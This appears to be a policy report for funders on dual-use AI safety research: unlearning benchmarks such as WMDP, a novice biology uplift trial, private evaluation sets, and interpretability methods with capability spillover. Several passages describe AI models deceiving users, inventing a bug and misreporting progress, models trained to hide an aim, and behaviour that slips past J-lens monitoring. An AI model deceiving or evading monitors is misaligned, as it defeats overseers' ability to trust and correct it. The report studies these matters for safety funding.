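The first term shrinks as the model's internal activity on hazardous texts becomes more like a novice's. The second stays small as long as the model's activity on ordinary Wikipedia text does not change, and α sets the weight of this second term. After unlearning, Yi-34B's accuracy on the public biology questions fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on the private questions fell to a similar level. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it lost only 3.9 percentage points. However, Zephyr-7B had large losses in introductory virology and computer security, subjects that defenders also need to know.

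This is decent evidence that proxy questions can track more hazardous knowledge. But it comes from only two models, and with 122 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of around eight percentage points. Li and colleagues also point out that a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model that passes may still be unable to put the steps together.

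How well unlearning works is more disputed. The Center for AI Safety wrote in *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary on its website, that unlearning the public material also "successfully removes" knowledge of the private questions. Open Philanthropy wrote a year later that existing unlearning methods "utterly fail" to remove information. They disagree partly because they use different standards. Open Philanthropy wanted even someone with the model's weights to be unable to recover the knowledge, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not stop people from retraining an open model.

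The benchmark also came with collections of texts for unlearning, which the researchers gathered from published biology papers and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other teams now train models on these texts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that used them to reduce two small models' hazardous knowledge further than an earlier method had, with slightly higher scores on MMLU. So in the clearest documented case of people training on a dangerous-capability benchmark's materials, the purpose is protective. But someone could also train a model on the same texts to teach it what they contain. Because the texts came from public sources, the collection would mainly save that person time.

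WMDP's public release has also made it useful to people who did not build it. Epoch AI lists parts of it among the tests that AI companies use for biological risk. A funder that had insisted on keeping the entire benchmark private would have prevented that use and most of the later work on unlearning.

Proxies suit tests of knowledge better than tests of skill. The flaw-finding team already uses a sort of proxy, because its tasks use flaws that developers have fixed. But an agent that learns to exploit old flaws can probably exploit new ones too, since the skill is the same. It is hard to think of a harmless related task that would measure this skill without also giving an agent practice at it.

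### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Their study was an uplift trial, which measures how much more people can do with AI than without it. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without instructions. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers.

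Like the WMDP team, the researchers used harmless substitutes. The virus in the trial does not cause disease, and the tasks did not connect into one working process. This made the trial safe enough to run with beginners, but it also meant nobody attempted the full job.

The trial's three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models seemed most useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

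The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. So few people finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with AI also tended to get through more steps of each task, even when they did not finish. The models tested are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

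The trial shows why written tests are not enough. Leading models already beat experts on many biology benchmarks. A panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without it, but both groups did much worse. Participants found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos make it easier to learn what healthy cells look like.

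An uplift trial also gives a developer less to reuse for training. Participants did the work by hand, so a model couldn't repeat it thousands of times with automatic scoring. They could switch freely between the three companies' models, so the main results don't show which model would most help someone make a weapon. The most reusable finding is probably that the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A developer could fix this to help ordinary biologists, but the fix would also help anyone else using the models, including someone trying to make a weapon.

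The trial's arrangement for publication is worth copying because it gave funders a say without letting them suppress an unwelcome result by themselves. An advisory board of ten experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publication before authorising it. Two of the trial's three funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had one representative on the board. The forum's seat is a little awkward because its members sell the models in the trial, but one person could hardly control the decision.

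### Grants, contracts and in-house teams

Britain's AI Security Institute separates sensitive testing from open research partly by funding them differently. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers academics and non-profits in many countries £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants* page. The fund's subjects include cyberattacks and AI misuse, so the institute does not reserve those topics for secret work. It may use the researchers' findings when it tests real models.

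For much of its outside work on cyber and autonomous capabilities, the government used a contract instead. DSIT awarded it to Rethink Priorities UK for £5 million, double the initial estimate and 25 times the largest Challenge Fund grant, according to the award notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025). DSIT received 18 bids and signed the contract on 1 July 2025. It described the work only in general terms, as research and evaluations to support decisions about AI security.

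A contract suits sensitive work because the buyer can normally specify every output, own it and forbid the contractor to disclose it. But under DSIT's standard grant agreement, the team owns its results and can generally publish them. The notice does not give the confidentiality terms for Rethink Priorities, but a contract makes strict terms easy to impose.

The AI Security Institute keeps some of the work in-house. It says "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive, and its research agenda omits the details of its research on dual-use science, where the concern is misuse. The institute had built more than 80 automated cyber tests by the time of the agenda, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

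Outsiders therefore get very different amounts of information about different parts of the institute's work:

| Work | Who does it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect, a toolkit for running evaluations | The institute | The software itself |
| AgentHarm | The institute | Most of the method and the public tasks, but not the held-out tasks |
| Cyber and autonomy evaluations under contract | Rethink Priorities UK | The price, the contractor and a short description in the award notice |
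| In-house cyber tests | The institute | A summary of methods and some findings |
| Dual-use science | The institute | That the work exists, and its general aim |

AgentHarm uses tiered release, in which different groups get different parts of the same evaluation. People have downloaded the public version thousands of times, and the institute also uses held-out tasks when it tests models before their release. If a model refuses nearly every public request but complies with similar held-out ones, its developer may have trained it on the public set.

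Keeping tasks private is difficult because evaluators who test a model through a company's online service send every task to the company's computers. A funder that pays for a private test set should therefore make sure the team has the company's written promise not to keep the tasks or train on them. For the most sensitive tasks, the team may need to run the model on computers that the company can't monitor, which few companies will allow for their best models.

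Tiered release can apply to models as well as tests. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users a model without hazardous knowledge and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the full version after checking their identities. A funder could use the same checks to decide who gets an evaluation's hardest tasks.

### Who checks a secret test

Private tests can be wrong without anyone outside noticing. Wang and colleagues could find the weakness in R-Judge's scoring because they had the benchmark's data. Li and colleagues criticized the private tests that AI companies used in 2024. The tests covered a few specific routes to harm, so a model could do badly on them and still be dangerous, and outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards.

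A team at the AI Security Institute stress-tests the institute's claims and methods. This should catch many statistical mistakes, but the team works for the same employer as the people it checks. AI companies also see results for their own models and may dispute them, but they have a strong reason to dispute a finding that a model is dangerous and hardly any reason to dispute a finding that it is safe. Secrecy is therefore most likely to hide the more harmful mistake, which is wrongly clearing a model.

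The case for secrecy is strong when release would give attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere, such as WMDP's 122 private questions or new working exploits. It is much weaker for the number of tasks, the scoring rules, the statistical methods and the scores of human experts. Outsiders can find many errors from these alone. For example, they can quickly calculate the margin of error on WMDP's private set without reading the questions.

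Some errors, such as a question with the wrong answer marked as correct, can only be found by reading the tasks themselves. A funder could pay a second vetted team to rerun a sample and publish whether the team got the same result. This would add little to the cost of a £5 million contract, but a £50,000 grant might not cover it.

Funders could also agree in advance when a private test will become public. Once freely available models can pass a task, publishing it gives attackers very little and lets outsiders check whether the original results were sound. This would suit tests involving software flaws, which become less useful to attackers as people install fixes, but not the answers to the hardest virology questions, because a laboratory method that works today will probably still work in ten years.

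## Whether interpretability research can be kept apart from capability work

Funders can separate interpretability research from capability work when a project clearly aims at one or the other, but researchers increasingly use the same methods for both. The documented capability gains from interpretability are still modest. If they grow, they will be harder for funders to contain than the gains from evaluation, because an interpretability method is often a short formula that anyone can use after reading the paper.

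### Three methods and what they give a user

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called an activation.

Some interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in the numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as a place or an emotion. A single number rarely has one clear meaning, so researchers often train a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each activation x as a mix of patterns from a large dictionary:

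x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a pattern and each f is its strength in this activation. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the total strength, so most of the strengths end up at zero. Researchers then read the texts in which a pattern is strong and label it, which gives the user a searchable index of concepts inside the model. But such dictionaries are expensive to train, as Gurnee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and someone still has to interpret each pattern.

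The researchers, who work at Anthropic, developed their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which takes less compute. They measured how a small change in an activation at a given layer alters the model's final activations, both for the same token and for later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 sample texts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's last step produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the list contained "ERROR" when the company's model Claude was processing code with a bug that nobody had pointed out.

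Tracing a computation means finding the steps that lead from an input to an answer. Researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows estimates of how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They can also test a suspected step by changing it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A readout of the model's layers showed "spider" partway through, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

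Steering changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. The user adds a multiple of a pattern v to an activation h while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative α suppresses it. Zou and colleagues used this method to make a model's answers more honest without retraining it.

A developer could use any of these methods to find and correct a fault, whether it is a tendency to deceive or a mistake in arithmetic.

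### Better architectures and training

The best-known early case of interpretability leading to a new architecture is H3, a language-model design from December 2022. Its developers credited Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a model that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Most language models compare every token with every other, so computation grows with the square of the text's length, n. In H3 it grows with n log n, so going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 takes about 13 times the computation instead of 100 times.

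H3 shows that interpretability can suggest an idea, but it does not show that leading models improved as a result. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (April 2023), Hobbhahn and Chan judged that research on the workings of particular networks had produced very few capability gains, apart from two cases. They thought most advances had come from high-level insights and trial and error.

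Chris Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, defines interpretability broadly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he argues that long study of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens, has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", though some of these analyses may have been informal and relied on intuition. By his definition, engineers who look inside a model to improve it are already doing interpretability, so a funder can't assume that research called interpretability is safety research.

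The clearest number comes from robotics. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helps or harms the finished model, to identify harmful demonstrations in a robot's training data. The team achieved state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data. This is a capability gain, but it counts as interpretability only on a broad definition, because influence functions trace behaviour to training data more than to internal computations.

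A more recent approach uses a model's internals as a source of rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) use probes to estimate from a model's activations whether a claim is factually correct, then train a model to produce claims that score highly on the probes. This could be valuable for open-ended writing, where nobody can check every sentence by hand. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses interpretability to examine training data and shape what a model learns from it.

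Safety researchers and customers both want factual accuracy. In Hobbhahn and Chan's 2023 post, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised the concern that training on a probe might break the interpretability technique and make the model's failures more subtle. The developer would then have a better product but could no longer rely on the same probe to monitor it.

Such uses still seem uncommon. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. Orgad and colleagues also point to a study which found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their concepts, rather than crediting them with changes to training or architecture.

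### Cheaper changes to behaviour

Retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new problems. A developer who could find and change only the part responsible for a fault would save money and could respond faster. Orgad and colleagues describe such "surgical" fixes as not yet fully practical. In AxBench, a comparison of ways to steer language models, prompting and fine-tuning often worked better than interpretability methods, so companies have little reason yet to prefer interpretability-based steering for most commercial purposes.

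The J-lens led to a different kind of change. Gurnee and colleagues had found that Claude's reasoning partly depends on patterns for words it might say later. They guessed that training Claude on what it would say about a task if interrupted would also change how it did the task.

To test this, the researchers had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, start 10,000 tasks and stopped it at a random point in each. They then had the model write a reflection based on principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave. They removed the principles and trained the model only on the reflections, not on doing the tasks.

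The trained model was more honest even when nobody interrupted it. In 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug and then had to report its progress, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. In 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive a user, the deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. These are large improvements, but they come from one small model, and another language model graded the answers.

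Knowledge of a model's internals can also help people weaken its safeguards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes malicious exploitation among the field's risks.

### Acceptance in military systems

If armed forces could see why an AI system behaves as it does, they might accept a system they would otherwise reject. DARPA's explainable AI programme rested on that expectation, but the programme's aims aren't evidence that its explanations led to any system being adopted. Without such evidence, the idea remains conjecture.

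Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that AI's opacity is a problem where the law requires decisions to be explainable. Interpretability research might therefore lead a bank or hospital to adopt an AI system, and it could have a similar effect on an army.

The J-lens, however, would not give a careful military tester much assurance. Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring with it is enough to catch misbehaviour. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the patterns it detects, and it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token. A less careful tester might trust it anyway. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as another risk, and false confidence in a weapon could be deadly.

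### The 2023 debate about publishing

In April 2023, alignment researchers debated on the forum LessWrong whether to publish interpretability research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that some of it should eventually be withheld. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if researchers ever understood models well enough to matter for safety, he expected them to find serious capability gains first. He argued that they should then share their results only within a network of people committed to not using them to advance capabilities.

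A contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who signed as Lucius, thought that proper alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without any training, that was roughly as good as OpenAI's early model GPT-2. He argued that anyone who could do that would probably also see how to build a much better one. On this view, interpretability research that is harmless to publish is also unlikely to help much with safety.

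Nanda favoured openness. He accepted that real understanding would help both safety and capabilities, but thought that tracking every indirect effect would stall a small field that needed to grow. He cared more about which research people choose to do, since a project too harmful to publish is probably not worth starting. Stephen Casper, another contributor, added that many techniques that make models more interpretable also make them worse at their tasks, which is a reason to publish the techniques.

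Another argument for openness is based on viewing interpretability as engineering. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that software tools improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. This argument is weaker if the most important results are a few big insights, which a small group could find and keep to itself.

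Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first, and publish the rest widely. They also warned that a small number of publications would probably account for most of the impact. If so, a team's record of harmless papers should give a funder little assurance that the next one will be harmless.

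Everyone in this debate needed a way to predict which findings would help capabilities more than safety. Lucius doubted that anyone could, because an insight's uses might take years to become clear. Nanda thought researchers could at least ask whether a result would directly help someone build a more capable model without also helping them understand it better.

### What later results did to each side

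Results from 2025 and 2026 have weakened the argument that interpretability is too primitive to affect training. Researchers have used models' internal features as rewards and built a training method on findings from the J-lens. Another commenter on Soares's post had relayed a prediction that developers would look to interpretability for ideas as trial and error on large models became too expensive. The new training methods fit that prediction, though researchers might have developed them anyway.

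The published results fall far short of the understanding that worried Lucius. Anthropic reports that the patterns the J-lens reads account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Soares's condition for secrecy therefore doesn't seem to have been met in published research, though a company that discovered a large gain would have good commercial reasons not to publish it.

Anthropic released code for the J-lens and a public demonstration on open-weight models. Nanda, who now leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on such a model. In August 2026, the month after publication, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops its own language models, gave a mathematical account of the lens in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. They also proposed a change that they report makes it better at finding intermediate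 concepts. This openness let Anthropic's competitors check the method within weeks, but they could also have used it in that time to improve their products.

Open materials can also expose weak evidence. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens partly on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. They used the lens to detect signs of a hidden aim in one of these models, even on ordinary requests. But *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), a project supported by Coefficient Giving, found that interpretability results on such models depend strongly on how the models were trained. The project released all its trained models and code, so other teams can check whether their own methods work only on models that happen to be easy to interpret.

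### Applying a scope clause to the J-lens

Suppose a university team had applied for a grant to do the J-lens research. Its proposal would have been to look for patterns that a model can put into words, and to test whether they work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe supports conscious thought. This has a civilian purpose, so it would pass the test in Horizon Europe. It would also pass the primary-contribution test, because the main result would be an explanation of how a model works. (The Cooperative AI Foundation would still reject it for concerning a single model.)

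Those decisions would have been right about the lens. But the reflection training grew out of the findings, so the team probably couldn't have described it in the application. Gurnee and colleagues call it "a new general-purpose training technique". They used it to make a model more honest, but a company could try replacing the ethical principles with advice on writing efficient code. The team doesn't know how broadly the technique generalises, so this might not work.

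A clause written beforehand would therefore have classified the paper's actual results correctly, partly because the researchers chose to apply their discovery to honesty. A funder could have influenced that choice only through a condition in the grant agreement. Under DSIT's standard terms, for example, a team could move from reading models to training them only if its list of funded activities covered both.

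### What a funder can withhold

Evaluation teams can publish their method and scores while keeping their tasks private. Withholding the sensitive part is much harder with a method like the J-lens. Anyone with an open-weight model can calculate the same averages from the description in the paper, so withholding the code would delay them only a little.

A team could more easily withhold what it computes for a particular model, such as labelled features or trained probes, but this often achieves little. Outsiders can do almost nothing with the probes for a closed model, because most interpretability methods require access to the model's weights. For an open model, they can usually train their own probes. A private set of hacking tasks is more useful to outsiders because it works on any model.

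A funder can restrict access to some products of interpretability research. A labelled list of features connected to dangerous abilities in an open model could take a lot of work to produce, and so could a model trained to hide its misbehaviour. The funder can share these only with vetted laboratories, as it would an evaluation's private tasks. It can influence the methods themselves mainly by choosing which projects to support.

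### Wording a clause for interpretability

A clause barring all interpretability research that could improve capabilities would exclude nearly the whole field. A ban on changing a model's architecture or training would be easier to apply, but it would exclude useful safety work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, describes changes to both that are intended to make a model easier to explain. Developers label the training data with concepts and route the model's predictions through those concepts, so users can calculate how much each one contributed to an answer.

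If a funder banned work that gives models new capabilities, reviewers who read the ban literally could mistakenly reject some interpretability research. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, describes interpretability itself as a capability that researchers can train into a model.

A better clause would depend on why the team is changing the model. It could read: "We do not fund projects that use knowledge of a model's internals mainly to improve its general performance or reduce its cost. Teams may change a model to explain, monitor or control its behaviour, if they report its general capabilities before and after the change."

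This is how a ban on changing models and the proposed clause would treat the cases above:

| Project | Ban on changing architecture or training | Proposed clause |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens | Eligible | Eligible |
| Reflection training for honesty | Excluded | Eligible, with capability scores |
| Inherently interpretable models | Excluded | Eligible, with capability scores |
| Rewards from probes for factual accuracy | Excluded | Reviewers must decide |
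| H3 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Choosing better training data for robots | Excluded | Excluded |

The project on factual accuracy is a difficult case because truthfulness scores tend to rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues found. A criterion from Open Philanthropy's technical safety call might help. Open Philanthropy preferred work on competent misbehaviour to work on mistakes, and it excluded invented facts because it expected them to become rarer as models improved. By that standard, the reflection training would qualify and the rewards for accuracy would not. But Orgad and colleagues list invented facts among the failures that persist or even get worse in larger models. If they are right, a funder has a better reason to pay for the accuracy project.

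Reviewers could also ask a question from Schmidt Sciences' research agenda: what evidence would show that a method has changed a model's learned goals and not just its performance on familiar inputs? For the reflection training, a team might test the model's honesty in kinds of work it never encountered in training.

Funders should be careful about rewarding interpretability research just for being useful. Orgad and colleagues want the field to judge research by the actions it makes possible, and their examples of good outcomes include better performance as well as safety. UK AISI also scored proposals to the Alignment Project on actionability. Unless a funder specifies which actions count, a method that makes models cheaper to train could score higher than one that helps people notice when a model is deceiving them.
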